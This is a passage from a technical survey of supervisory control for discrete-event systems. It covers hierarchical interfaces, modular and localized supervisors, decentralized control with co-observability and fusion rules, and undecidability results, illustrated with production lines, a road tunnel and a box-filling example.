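5. Immediately after a request, the low level can still reach every answer that the interface allows to it, using only private events.
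6. Whenever no request is waiting, the low level can reach a marked state using only private events.

Each level must also be nonblocking when combined with the interface. Leduc and colleagues proved that the whole system is then nonblocking. The argument starts from any state the system can reach. If a request is waiting, the low level can still finish, but it has to send an answer to do so, and the high level must accept that answer. According to its own model, the high level can then complete its task through some sequence of private events, requests and answers. The low level accepts each of these requests and can produce each of the answers. After the last answer, the low level can reach a marked state by itself, so the whole system has finished.

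The first two conditions concern only the lists of events and the interface. Each of the others compares the interface with one level, so a program can check it without a model of the other level. A program can also check controllability one level at a time. For the low level, the interface counts as part of the supervisor, and the supervisor and interface together must not disable an uncontrollable event. For the high level, the interface counts as part of the plant, because it limits when an answer can arrive. A computer that can handle N states can therefore check a system with around N² states, made of two levels with N states each.

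Supervision through the interface is somewhat less permissive because the high level cannot observe or forbid private events of the low level. If the drill overheats halfway through a job, a single supervisor could redirect the next workpiece at once, but the high level has to wait for the answer. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the interface allows the answer "failed" but this particular drill never fails, the system violates the fifth condition, even though it may be nonblocking. The engineer then has to change the interface or the subsystem until the check succeeds.

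In return, an engineer can replace one level without rechecking the other, as long as the interface stays the same. Leduc and colleagues suggest that vendors could sell libraries of already verified components. Their example is a small production line with three cells and a packaging machine. After a request to polish a part, the low level dips it in acid and polishes it, then repeats both steps. The high level observes none of this. The example illustrates the method but is too small to test how well it scales.

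### Requirements that need no synthesis

For some systems, the requirements can serve as supervisors exactly as the engineer wrote them. Martijn Goorden and colleagues, in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, started from industrial models, including a waterway lock and a production line, in which synthesis had added no restrictions to the requirements. They looked for properties that would have predicted this. Their conditions are, in slightly simplified form:

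- The components share no events.
- Each component can get from any of its states to any other, and at least one of its states is marked.
- Each requirement states that a controllable event needs some condition on the states of components. For example, a motor may start only if a sensor reads "clear". No event has more than one requirement.
- Some combination of states satisfies the condition.
- The condition refers only to sensors, which are components whose events are all uncontrollable.

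Since no requirement restricts an uncontrollable event, controllability holds automatically. For the same reason, every sensor can always reach all its states, whatever the other components are doing, so any condition can become true. A component that needs a restricted event to reach a marked state can therefore wait until the sensor readings allow the event. Two requirements for the same event could prevent this if their conditions involve incompatible sensor readings.

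The condition on sensors is too strict for many real systems. For example, a hydraulic arm may have one actuator to extend it and another to retract it, and each may switch on only if the other is off. Goorden and colleagues therefore drop this condition and instead draw a dependency graph with one node per component. For each requirement, an arrow runs from the component whose event is restricted to each component named in the requirement's condition.

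If the graph has no cycles, synthesis is still unnecessary. Components without outgoing arrows are unrestricted, so they can reach all their states. Components that depend only on these can then reach all their states too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining component in turn.

If the graph has a cycle, the system may or may not block. The arm's graph has an arrow in each direction between its actuators, but the arm never blocks because an actuator can always switch off. The two users who share two resources have a graph of the same shape and also meet every condition except the one on sensors, but they deadlock.

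Even then, only part of the system needs synthesis. A program finds each group of components that depend on one another in a cycle, and adds every component that depends on the group, directly or indirectly. It adds these because a supervisor for the cycle may make unreachable a state that a condition elsewhere depends on. The program then merges any groups that share a component, since their supervisors could otherwise each disable a different way out of the same state. Finally, it computes one supervisor for each remaining group. Together with the original requirements, these supervisors are nonblocking and maximally permissive, and no conflict check is needed.

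Goorden and colleagues applied the method to a training model of a production line with 28 actuators and 59 sensors, and to the control system of the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a road tunnel near Rotterdam.

| | Production line | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 75 | 492 |
| Requirements | 214 | 1,668 |
| States of the plant | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.87 × 10²²⁶ |
| Time for a single supervisor | 370 s | too large to compute |
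| Problems left after the analysis | five, with at most 512 states each | one, with 157 components and 1.48 × 10⁸⁷ states |
| Time to solve them | under 1 s each | 19.4 s |

Two other methods failed on the full tunnel model with 4 GB of memory. Compositional synthesis ran out of memory before it produced a supervisor. Multilevel synthesis produced a set of supervisors in 220 seconds on average, but two programs then ran out of memory while checking them for conflict.

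The dependency graph can indicate a possible conflict where none exists, because it shows which components a condition refers to but not what the condition requires of them. In the production line, the five small supervisors added no restrictions beyond the requirements, so synthesis was unnecessary there too.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that components move independently. For example, a sensor that detects an open barrier cannot change until a motor moves the barrier. Goorden and colleagues cite a 2001 finding that a supervisor may be free of deadlock in a model without such interactions and still deadlock on the physical system. An engineer can model the interaction with shared events, but must then merge the motor and the sensor into one component to meet the first condition. The merged component is no longer a sensor, so the analysis has to rely on the graph.

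The models of locks, movable bridges and tunnels that the group built with the Dutch infrastructure agency all meet the relaxed conditions. Engineers of these systems already tend to write requirements in this form, because safety analyses list the states in which a particular action would be dangerous. Some well-known manufacturing examples, however, are hard to express in this form.

### Trees of smaller problems

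Multilevel synthesis also uses the requirements to divide a system, but it gives a weaker guarantee. It arranges the work as a tree in which each node contains some of the requirements and all the components they mention, and a program computes a supervisor for each node. To build the tree, the program counts the requirements that each pair of components shares and clusters the most closely linked components.

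A bus is a component that shares requirements with many others, and it can spoil the clustering by pulling them all into one large problem. An earlier method separated buses from the other components at the top of the tree. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, by Baubekova and colleagues, also looks for buses inside each cluster and puts them as low in the tree as possible. The table gives the total number of states across all supervisors for each of two systems. The first is part of the Production Cell, with six components and 12 requirements, and the second is the production line above.

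| Tree | Part of the Production Cell | Production line |
|---|---|---|
| No buses | 18,118 | 50,638 |
| One global bus | 125,880 | about 260,000 |
| Local buses | 5,089 | 7,393 |

In the Production Cell, the global bus was one arm of a robot. Separating it made matters worse because the robot itself shares requirements with many components, and nearly all of them ended up in a single problem whose supervisor had 125,516 states. Treating the robot as a local bus split this problem into smaller ones. For the production line, local buses increased the number of supervisors from 24 to 50 but made the largest ones much smaller. A single supervisor for the whole line has 2.2 × 10²⁵ states.

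These totals leave out the conflict check. The tree makes the supervisors smaller, but it guarantees a nonblocking result only if the requirements are prefix-closed and there is no further task to complete. Otherwise, an engineer still has to check the supervisors together, the step that failed for the tunnel. The production line is an exception because synthesis adds nothing to its requirements, so its separate supervisors cannot conflict.

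### Splitting a correct supervisor

The third approach, described in *Supervisor localization* (Cai and Wonham, 2010), reverses the order of work by first computing a supervisor for the whole system and then splitting it into local controllers, one for each component. Each local controller forbids only events of its own component. Wonham and colleagues contrast this with modular control, which assigns a supervisor to each specification rather than to each component.

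As an example, suppose that one machine puts parts into a buffer with a single place and a second machine takes them out. A supervisor can forbid a machine from starting but not from finishing. The second machine empties the buffer when it starts, and a task is complete when both machines are idle. The best single supervisor has six states:

| Buffer | First machine | Second machine | Start of first machine | Start of second machine |
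|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | idle | idle | enabled | disabled |
| Empty | idle | working | enabled | impossible |
| Empty | working | idle | impossible | disabled |
| Empty | working | working | impossible | impossible |
| Full | idle | idle | disabled | enabled |
| Full | idle | working | disabled | impossible |

To obtain the first machine's controller, an algorithm groups these states into cells that satisfy two rules:

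- No event of the first machine is enabled in one state of a cell and disabled in another.
- If an event can occur in several states of a cell, it leads from all of them into one common cell.

The states of a cell must also agree on which tasks count as complete. *New results on supervisor localization, with case studies* later showed that it is enough for any one component to meet this requirement.

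Two cells are enough here, one for the empty buffer and one for the full buffer. The first machine's start is always either enabled or impossible in the "empty" cell, and always disabled in the "full" cell. The same two cells work for the second machine, so two controllers with two states each replace the six-state supervisor.

The entries marked "impossible" give the algorithm more freedom to group states, because a controller can either permit or forbid an event that the plant cannot execute. A state in which an event is impossible is compatible both with a state in which the event is enabled and with one in which it is disabled, but those two are not compatible with each other. Cells may therefore overlap. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures* (Cai and Wonham, 2013) gives an example with three states in which two overlapping cells are enough,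 but any division into non-overlapping cells needs three.

The local controllers together do exactly what the original supervisor does. Whatever state the system is in, the controller of each component is in a cell that contains this state. By the first rule, it makes the same decision about its own events as the supervisor would. The second rule ensures that it is still in a correct cell after the next event. If SUP is the behaviour under the original supervisor, G is the plant and LOC₁, …, LOCₙ are the local controllers, then

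G ∥ LOC₁ ∥ … ∥ LOCₙ

generates the same strings as SUP and completes the same tasks. If the original supervisor is nonblocking and maximally permissive, so are the local controllers together. Conversely, Cai and Wonham proved that, under a mild condition, every set of local controllers with this property comes from cells that follow the rules.

A solution always exists, because every component can run a copy of the whole supervisor. However, the theorem does not guarantee small local controllers, and the original supervisor must still be computed. For large systems, engineers first compute modular supervisors and coordinators and then split each of these, as Cai and Wonham did for the Production Cell. Whether the resulting controllers conflict then depends on the coordinators, not on the splitting.

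### What the components have to communicate

In the buffer example, the first machine's controller moves from "full" to "empty" when the second machine starts, so the second machine has to report its starts. Likewise, the first machine has to report when it finishes. The remaining two events never change the state of the other machine's controller, so neither machine needs to report them.

In general, the algorithm finds these communication events in the same way. For each local controller, it keeps the component's own events and any outside event that moves the controller from one cell to another, and drops the rest. In the best case, no outside event remains and the components need not communicate. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2012) write in *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay* that communication is usually necessary, and compare the components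 to motorists at a congested intersection without traffic lights, who rely on signals from nearby vehicles.

The equivalence theorem assumes that messages arrive instantly. In the buffer example, a late message does no harm, because each message permits a machine to start and a delay only makes the machine wait. A late message can do harm when it withdraws permission. If two carts share a zone with room for only one, each must send a message when it enters to keep the other out, and if that message is late, both may enter. Delays can also cause blocking. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one component acts before it receives the message about an event in the other, and the two can then no longer complete their task together.

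A test for problems caused by late messages adds a channel to the model for each message that may be late. When an event r occurs, its channel stays busy until a new event r′ marks the message's arrival, and r cannot occur again before then. The system tolerates the delay if, once the new events are erased, it behaves exactly as it did without the channels and can still continue in all the same ways. The engineer then knows which messages need a fast channel.

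This test has to cover all the delayed messages together, because delays that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. It therefore requires a model of the whole system with its channels, which may take a lot of computation. An uncontrollable r requires a further check, because a real machine will not wait for the channel to become free.

Localization can also start from a supervisor that does not observe every event. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Zhang, Cai and Wonham, 2015) constructs local controllers that change state only when an observable event occurs. The cells then group sets of states that the supervisor cannot distinguish, and there can be exponentially many such sets. The algorithm still chooses which observable events each component needs information about. Cai and Wonham warn that if an engineer instead fixes in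 advance which events each component observes, the components may be unable to match the best single supervisor.

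## When can supervisors that see different events enforce one goal?

Localization starts from a working supervisor and determines which events each component needs information about. In many systems, however, fixed sensors and actuators determine which events each supervisor can observe and control. Decentralized control addresses whether separate supervisors can still achieve a given specification K within these limits.

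Cieslak and colleagues formulated the problem in 1988. Their example, according to Overkamp and van Schuppen's *Maximal Solutions in Decentralized Supervisory Control* (2000), was the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages reliably over an unreliable link. The sender attaches an extra bit to each message, alternating between 0 and 1, so that the receiver can tell a new message from a repeated one. The two ends observe different events but must together deliver each message once and in order.

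In the general model, supervisor i observes the events in a set Oᵢ and can forbid those in a set Cᵢ. An event that belongs to no Cᵢ is uncontrollable. The natural projection Pᵢ erases from a run every event outside Oᵢ. Two runs s and s′ look alike to supervisor i if Pᵢ(s) = Pᵢ(s′), and the supervisor must then make the same decisions after both. For each event, a fixed fusion rule combines only the supervisors' current decisions.

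### One supervisor with incomplete observations

Suppose a left feeder can drop one part into a box (a), a right feeder can drop another (b), and a press can close the box (c). The two parts may arrive in either order. The press can close the box at any point, which ends the run. Only c is controllable.

A single supervisor that observes only a cannot enforce a specification that forbids closing the box once the right part is in it. The supervisor cannot distinguish the empty run ε from the run b, but the specification allows c after ε and forbids it after b.

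Lin and Wonham's condition of observability excludes such cases. K is observable if, for all runs s and s′ in K̄ that look alike and every controllable event σ,

s′σ ∈ K̄ and sσ ∈ L together imply sσ ∈ K̄.

Observability requires that if σ is allowed after one run and possible after another that looks the same to the supervisor, it is allowed after both. A single supervisor can make the plant generate exactly K̄ if and only if K is controllable and observable, a standard theorem that *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates.

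The supervisor does not have to know which run has occurred. If the specification instead forbids closing the box once the left part is in it, the supervisor still cannot distinguish ε from b, but the same decision is right after both. Normality, the condition from local synthesis, is stricter than observability. This specification is observable but not normal, because the supervisor does not observe the press and could not tell afterwards whether the press had closed the box too late.

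### Co-observability

The usual fusion rule for several supervisors is conjunctive, meaning that an event may occur unless a supervisor that can forbid it does so. Modular supervisors use the same rule. So when an event must be forbidden, one supervisor that can forbid it and has enough information to do so is enough.

K is co-observable if the following holds for every run s in K̄ and every controllable event σ that is possible after s but would violate the specification. Some supervisor i can forbid σ, and

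Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s))σ ∩ K̄ = ∅.

The set Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s)) contains every string that looks like s to supervisor i. The equation means that σ is not allowed after any of these strings, so supervisor i can forbid σ without ruling out anything the specification permits. Different supervisors may have to act after different strings, and no supervisor needs enough information to enforce K alone.

Cieslak and colleagues proved the existence theorem for prefix-closed specifications, and Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, developed the theory for specifications that concern the whole system. Schmidt, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, states it in a form that includes completed tasks. For a nonempty K inside Lₘ, there are supervisors that jointly achieve K under the conjunctive rule, without blocking, if and only if

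1. K is controllable,
2. K is co-observable, and
3. K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

To see why co-observability is necessary, suppose that some supervisors achieve K and must forbid σ after the run s. Under the conjunctive rule, some supervisor i that can forbid σ must do so after observing Pᵢ(s). It makes the same decision after every run that looks like s to it, so σ cannot occur after any of those runs. Since the supervisors permit everything in K̄, extending any of those runs by σ must give a run outside K̄, which is what co-observability requires.

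For the converse, let each supervisor forbid an event in Cᵢ exactly when the specification allows that event after none of the runs consistent with the supervisor's observations. The supervisor then never forbids an event the specification allows, because the actual run is consistent with its observations. If a controllable event would violate the specification, co-observability guarantees that at least one supervisor forbids it. Controllability ensures that no uncontrollable event violates the specification. By induction on the length of the run, the system generates exactly K̄.

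The third condition, which a single supervisor also needs, is that K̄ ∩ Lₘ, the set of tasks the controlled system completes, equals K. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) uses a slightly weaker condition because its supervisors also have marked states. A task counts as complete only if the plant and both supervisors mark it, so a supervisor can reject a task that the plant marks. The paper requires only that a run in K̄ ∩ Lₘ belong to K if it looks to each supervisor like some task in K. Both versions of the condition hold automatically when K is prefix-closed.

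This theorem does not require the separate conflict check that modular control needs. K is the joint behaviour the designer wants, so the designer has to resolve any conflict between rules when choosing K. In *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems in Canonical Temporal Logic*, Seow describes decentralized control under co-observability as modular control with local partial observation that needs no further coordination.

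The condition takes a simpler form if each supervisor can forbid exactly those controllable events that it observes. Overkamp and van Schuppen argue that most communication problems satisfy this assumption. A controllable, prefix-closed K is then co-observable if and only if it is decomposable, meaning that

K = P₁⁻¹(P₁(K)) ∩ P₂⁻¹(P₂(K)) ∩ L.

This condition means that any possible run that looks acceptable to both supervisors is acceptable. It resembles the conditional decomposability used with coordinators, but a designer using a coordinator can add events to what the supervisors observe until the condition holds.

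### Forbidding by default

The conjunctive rule permits an event when no supervisor has grounds to forbid it. The disjunctive rule, which Prosser, Kam and Kwatny introduced in 1997, forbids an event by default and allows it only if a supervisor that controls the event permits it.

Its existence condition is the mirror image of co-observability. Whenever K allows a controllable event σ after a run s, some supervisor i with σ in Cᵢ must be able to tell that σ is safe:

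(Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s)) ∩ K̄)σ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

After every run within the specification that looks like s to the supervisor, σ must be either allowed or impossible. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) gives the theorem that two supervisors can achieve K under the disjunctive rule if and only if K meets this condition, is controllable and satisfies K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

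The choice of rule matters only for events that several supervisors control. If only one supervisor controls σ, both conditions reduce to observability for that event. Both conditions also hold if K is observable for each supervisor separately.

*A general architecture for decentralized supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) divides the controllable events into two groups and applies the conjunctive rule to one and the disjunctive rule to the other. This is more general than using either rule for all events. A suitable division is easy to find because each condition concerns one event at a time, so a designer can test every event against both conditions. With 20 controllable events, 40 tests are enough to find a suitable division among about a million possibilities.

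### One plant and three goals

Now let two supervisors control the press. Supervisor 1 observes only a, supervisor 2 observes only b, and both can forbid c. Consider three specifications:

- **At most one part:** the lid does not fit over two parts, so c is forbidden only after both a and b.
- **Both parts:** customers need both, so c is allowed only after both a and b.
- **None or both:** an empty box is acceptable and so is a complete one, but c is forbidden after exactly one of a and b.

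All three are controllable, because only c can violate them.

| Parts in the box | Observed by supervisor 1 | Observed by supervisor 2 | At most one part | Both parts | None or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | allow | forbid | allow |
| Left | a | nothing | allow | forbid | forbid |
| Right | nothing | b | allow | forbid | forbid |
| Both | a | b | forbid | allow | allow |
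| Rule that works | | | disjunctive | conjunctive | neither |

For "at most one part", each supervisor can safely permit c until it observes its own part, because the box holds at most one part before then. Under the disjunctive rule, the press stays available until both parts are in the box. The conjunctive rule fails because one of the supervisors would have to forbid c when both parts are present. If supervisor 1 does so, it must also forbid c when only the left part is there, since it observes a in both cases. The same problem arises for supervisor 2 and the right part.

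For "both parts", each supervisor can forbid c until its own part arrives, so the conjunctive rule permits c only when both have arrived. The disjunctive rule fails because one supervisor would have to permit c knowing only that its own part had arrived, so it would also permit c when the other part was missing.

Neither rule works for "none or both". When only the left part is in the box, c must be forbidden. Supervisor 1 has observed a, as it would if both parts were present, and supervisor 2 has observed nothing, as it would if the box were empty. Since c should be allowed in both of those cases, neither supervisor can forbid it when only the left part is present without also forbidding it when it should be allowed, so the conjunctive rule fails. When the box is empty, c must be allowed, but neither supervisor can safely permit it because the other's part might be present, so the disjunctive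 rule fails too.

A single supervisor that observed both a and b could enforce any of the three specifications, so the failures come entirely from dividing the observations among supervisors.

Yoo and Lafortune's combination helps when different events need different rules. Suppose the same station also has a printer that may label the box "complete" only once both parts are in it. If the press must follow "at most one part", neither rule works for both events, but using the disjunctive rule for the press and the conjunctive rule for the printer does. The combination cannot enforce "none or both", because both rules fail for the same event.

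The first two specifications also show that neither rule is more powerful than the other, as Yoo and Lafortune established in 2002. *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) gives a general method for such comparisons. It represents each fusion rule as a graph with one node for each combination of decisions. A node's colour shows whether the combination permits the event, and an edge's label lists the supervisors whose decisions differ between its two nodes. Rule A can do everything rule B can if and only if there is a map from B's graph to A's that preserves the colours and adds no supervisor to any label.

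Under the conjunctive rule, the event is permitted when both supervisors permit it, and becomes forbidden if either one changes its decision. No combination of decisions under the disjunctive rule has this property. If both supervisors permit the event, it stays permitted when one of them changes its decision. If only one permits it, it stays permitted when the other changes its decision. So there is no map from the conjunctive graph to the disjunctive one. By the same argument with "permit" and "forbid" exchanged, there is no map in the other direction.

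### What a supervisor can know

Researchers often describe co-observability informally in terms of what the supervisors know. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) makes this precise with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. A supervisor knows a fact after a run if the fact is true after every run that looks the same to that supervisor. This definition depends only on runs and observations, so it applies to simple automata.

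In these terms, a controllable K is co-observable if, whenever an event is possible but illegal, some supervisor that can forbid the event knows that it is illegal. Each supervisor therefore forbids an event if it knows that the event is illegal, and otherwise permits it.

Ricker and Rudie first tried a stronger condition, that some supervisor must always know whether an event is legal, but found it too demanding. For example, under the specification "both parts", neither supervisor knows that closing the box is legal when both parts are in it, because each has observed only one part. The conjunctive rule still correctly allows c, since neither supervisor forbids it.

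Under the conjunctive rule, a supervisor may permit an event because it knows the event is legal or because it does not know whether it is legal. Ritsuka and Rudie show that using a separate decision for the second case makes the supervisors' behaviour easier to understand but does not let them achieve any more specifications.

A supervisor can ignore runs that have already violated the specification, because the other supervisors' correct decisions will have prevented them. Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) found in *Do What You Know* that an epistemic condition published in 2007 required correct decisions even after such runs, and so rejected some specifications that supervisors can enforce.

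### Using what the other supervisor knows

Some specifications fail under both basic rules but become achievable if a supervisor can make its decision conditional on the other's knowledge. Yoo and Lafortune introduced conditional decisions in 2004. *Do What You Know* describes a version with four decisions:

- **On:** the supervisor knows that the event is legal or impossible.
- **Off:** the supervisor knows that the event is illegal.
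- **Weak off:** the supervisor knows that, if the event is legal, the other supervisor knows this. The event is then forbidden unless the other supervisor chooses "on".
- **Abstain:** none of these applies. If both supervisors abstain, the event is permitted.

In a variation on the box example, the box receives only one part, from the left or the right. Only a left part can turn out to be damaged, and the press may close the box only on an undamaged part. Supervisor 1 observes the arrival of a left part, and supervisor 2 observes the arrival of a right part and any damage.

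| Contents of the box | Closing it is | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | illegal | weak off | abstain | forbidden |
| Right part | legal | weak off | on | permitted |
| Sound left part | legal | abstain | abstain | permitted |
| Damaged left part | illegal | abstain | off | forbidden |

The conjunctive rule fails for the empty box because supervisor 1 cannot distinguish it from a box with a right part, and supervisor 2 cannot distinguish it from a box with a sound left part. The disjunctive rule fails for the sound left part, which looks like a damaged part to supervisor 1 and like an empty box to supervisor 2. With conditional decisions, supervisor 1 can forbid c when it has observed nothing, because supervisor 2 will override that decision if there is a right part.

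This method does not help with "none or both". Supervisor 1 never knows whether c is legal because, whether or not it has observed a, it cannot tell if the right part is there. Supervisor 2 never knows either, because it cannot tell if the left part is there. A supervisor can choose "weak off" only if, in every case it considers possible where the event is legal, the other supervisor knows that it is. Here neither supervisor ever knows that c is legal, so both always abstain.

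Later architectures allow several levels of inference, in which a supervisor reasons about what the other can infer about its own knowledge. These chains of inference must also start from a case in which some supervisor is certain, so adding levels does not help either.

### Rules whose messages do not mean "permit" or "forbid"

"None or both" is still enforceable if the supervisors' decisions can be used as arbitrary messages in the fusion rule. Supervisor 1 can send 1 if it has observed a and 0 otherwise, while supervisor 2 sends 0 if it has observed b and 1 otherwise. The messages then differ exactly when the box is empty or contains both parts, so an exclusive-or rule, which permits c when the messages differ, enforces the specification.

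However, *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable supervisors exist under the exclusive-or rule, even for two supervisors that send one bit each. Yin traces the difference from the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to monotonicity. Under those two rules, changing one supervisor's decision from "forbid" to "permit" can never change the combined decision from "permit" to "forbid", but under exclusive-or it can.

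This is consistent with an earlier result that covers a narrower class of supervisors. Qiu, Kumar and Chandra, in *Decentralized Control of Discrete Event Systems Using Prioritized Composition with Exclusion*, give a polynomial-time test for an architecture that includes an exclusive rule, under which an event may occur if exactly one supervisor permits it. Their supervisors permit such an event only when they can tell that it is legal, and forbid it by default. This restriction makes the test possible, but it also excludes the solution above, in which neither supervisor can ever tell whether c is legal.

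Supervisors can also send more than one bit. In the intersection-based architecture that Yin describes, each supervisor sends the set of states that the plant may be in, and the fusion centre intersects these sets. If the box is empty, supervisor 1 sends "empty or right part" and supervisor 2 sends "empty or left part", so the centre can tell that the box is empty. This architecture and the inference-based one can each achieve some specifications that the other cannot.

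### Testing for co-observability

Rudie and Wonham's original procedure for checking controllability and co-observability takes time exponential in the number of states. Rudie and Willems found a polynomial-time test for co-observability with two supervisors and a prefix-closed specification.

The test searches for a counterexample. For an event σ that both supervisors control, a counterexample consists of three runs within the specification. After the first run, s, σ is possible but illegal. The second run, s′, looks like s to supervisor 1, the third, s″, looks like s to supervisor 2, and σ is legal after both. Neither supervisor can then forbid σ after s without also forbidding it after a run where it is legal. If only one supervisor controls σ, the counterexample needs only s and the run that looks like s to that supervisor.

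To find such runs, the test builds an automaton that tracks three copies of the specification and one copy of the plant. The copies of the specification follow s′, s″ and s, and the plant also follows s. An event moves them as follows:

- If both supervisors observe the event, all three runs take it together.
- If only supervisor 1 observes it, s and s′ take it together, while s″ can take it separately.
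- If only supervisor 2 observes it, s and s″ take it together, while s′ can take it separately.
- If neither observes it, each run can take it separately.

These moves ensure that s′ and s″ always look like s to the corresponding supervisors. When the automaton reaches a combination that gives a counterexample, σ takes it to a "dump" state. The specification is co-observable if and only if the dump state is unreachable.

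For the specification "at most one part", the search needs three steps. Event a extends s and s′, and event b then extends s and s″, which gives s = ab, s′ = a and s″ = b. Event c, closing the box, is legal after a alone and after b alone but illegal after ab, so it leads to the dump state.

If the specification has n states and the plant has m, the automaton has at most n³m + 1 states. Here the plant and the specification each need five states, four for the contents of the box and one for the closed box, so the automaton has at most 626 states. In a counterexample for the disjunctive rule, σ is legal after s but possible and illegal after both s′ and s″. The test therefore follows the plant along s′ and s″ instead of s, which takes two copies of the plant rather than one. Qiu and colleagues put its complexity on the order of n³m².

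Each additional supervisor requires another copy of the specification, so the test is polynomial only for a fixed number of supervisors. With ten supervisors, even the five-state box would give an automaton with up to 5¹² (about 244 million) states. Yin notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of supervisors. The test also takes the plant as a single automaton, which can be too large for a plant with many components even before the specification is copied.

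A positive answer does not provide the supervisors. Rudie and Willems point out that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct them in general, which follows from Tsitsiklis's results for a single supervisor. The difficulty is that a supervisor must track the set of states the system may be in, and there can be exponentially many such sets. Instead of listing them all in advance, however, a supervisor can store only the current set and update it after each event it observes, which takes polynomial time per event. It then forbids an event in Cᵢ if the specification allows that event in none of the states in the set.

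## What can be done when the goal is not co-observable?

If a specification is not controllable, a designer can enforce its largest controllable part instead. This remedy does not carry over to co-observability, because a specification may have several maximal co-observable parts and no largest one.

Suppose two carts can each enter a zone once, in either order, but the zone has room for only one. Event a is cart 1 entering, and event b is cart 2 entering. Supervisor 1 observes and controls only a, and supervisor 2 only b. The specification is K = {ε, a, b}. After a, only supervisor 2 can forbid b, but it cannot observe a, and K allows b before any event has occurred. So K is not co-observable.

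The sublanguages {ε, a}, which keeps cart 2 out permanently, and {ε, b}, which keeps cart 1 out, are both co-observable. Each is maximal, because the only larger sublanguage of K is K itself, which is not co-observable. Their union is K, so co-observability is not closed under union.

The union argument for controllable languages relies on the fact that adding strings never harms controllability. It fails here because co-observability also depends on which strings a language leaves out. Under {ε, a}, supervisor 2 can forbid b after a only because b is never allowed, and adding the string b removes that justification.

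A single supervisor that controls both carts but observes neither has the same two maximal solutions, so partial observation alone can cause the problem. According to Wonham and colleagues, settling for any maximal solution is little help in practice, because a designer usually doesn't know where to look for one.

### What no algorithm can decide

A designer might accept any supervisors under which the plant never blocks and completes only tasks in K, but no algorithm can decide in general whether such supervisors exist. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, credit this result to Stavros Tripakis and John Thistle, who published their proofs in 2004 and 2005.

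The problem is undecidable only because the supervisors may achieve any part of K and the result must also be nonblocking. If the designer instead requires exactly K, an algorithm can test whether K meets the conditions of the existence theorem for co-observable specifications, which guarantee a nonblocking solution. If blocking does not matter, the question is easy to decide by checking the behaviour that remains when every controllable event is forbidden. This is the smallest possible behaviour, so if it violates K, no supervisors can satisfy K.

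The proof starts from joint observability, a problem that Tripakis (2001) defined in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*. Several observers each record everything they observe during a run of the plant, then send their records to a central point, which must determine whether the run belongs to K. An algorithm can check whether this is always possible for one observer, but no algorithm can do so for two or more.

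Tripakis proved this using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about numbered tiles with a word on the top and a word on the bottom. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. No algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. Here is a set with a solution:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | bc | c |

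Tile 1 followed by tile 2 spells "abc" both ways.

Now let a plant choose a sequence of tiles. It outputs either the top word of every tile or the bottom word of every tile, and after each word it outputs the tile's number. K contains the runs with top words. One observer records the letters and the other records the numbers. For the tiles above, the plant can produce a1bc2 from the top words and ab1c2 from the bottom words. Both runs give the records "abc" and "12", so the central point cannot tell them apart.

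The construction can leave out tiles with the same word on both sides, because one such tile solves the puzzle immediately. In general, the central point can always decide if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so an algorithm for deciding joint observability would solve Post's correspondence problem.

Supervisors have no central point to which they can send their records. But Tripakis, in *Decentralized Observation Problems*, a survey from 2005, points out that some plants let supervisors communicate indirectly by enabling and disabling events. This makes it possible to turn the tile puzzle into a control problem under the ordinary conjunctive rule:

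1. The plant produces a run as before. All its events are uncontrollable, and it ends with a signal that both supervisors observe.
2. Supervisor 1, which has observed the letters, can send a message in binary by enabling one of two events at a time. Supervisor 2 observes these events.
3. When the message ends, supervisor 2 enables either "top" or "bottom", which completes the task. The specification contains only the runs with the correct answer.

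If the puzzle has no solution, supervisor 1 can send all the letters, and supervisor 2 can compare them with the numbers and always answer correctly. If the puzzle has a solution, two runs that need different answers look the same to both supervisors. Any answer that completes one run can also complete the other, where it is wrong. The supervisors can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, which blocks the plant. So suitable supervisors exist exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

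In this construction, the plant can choose arbitrarily many tiles, so supervisor 2 may have to keep arbitrarily many numbers in memory. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) likewise trace the undecidability of joint observability to the length of the observed words. In a simpler example from Tripakis's survey, K = (ab)* and the plant can add any number of b's at the end. One observer counts the a's and the other counts the b's. Comparing the totals always shows whether the word is in K, but observers with finite memory cannot count arbitrarily high.

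A program can find finite-state supervisors if they exist by trying larger and larger automata, but it may run forever if they don't. Tripakis listed the finite-memory version of joint observability as an open problem in 2005.

The reduction from observation to control is shorter if the designer may choose any fusion rule. In *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, Ritsuka and Rudie (2022) add one controllable event γ that can follow every complete run of the plant, and allow it only after runs in K. Deciding whether to permit γ is then the same as deciding whether the run belongs to K. Control with an unrestricted fusion rule is therefore undecidable too, even when the specification is a single exact behaviour.

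### Problems that remain decidable

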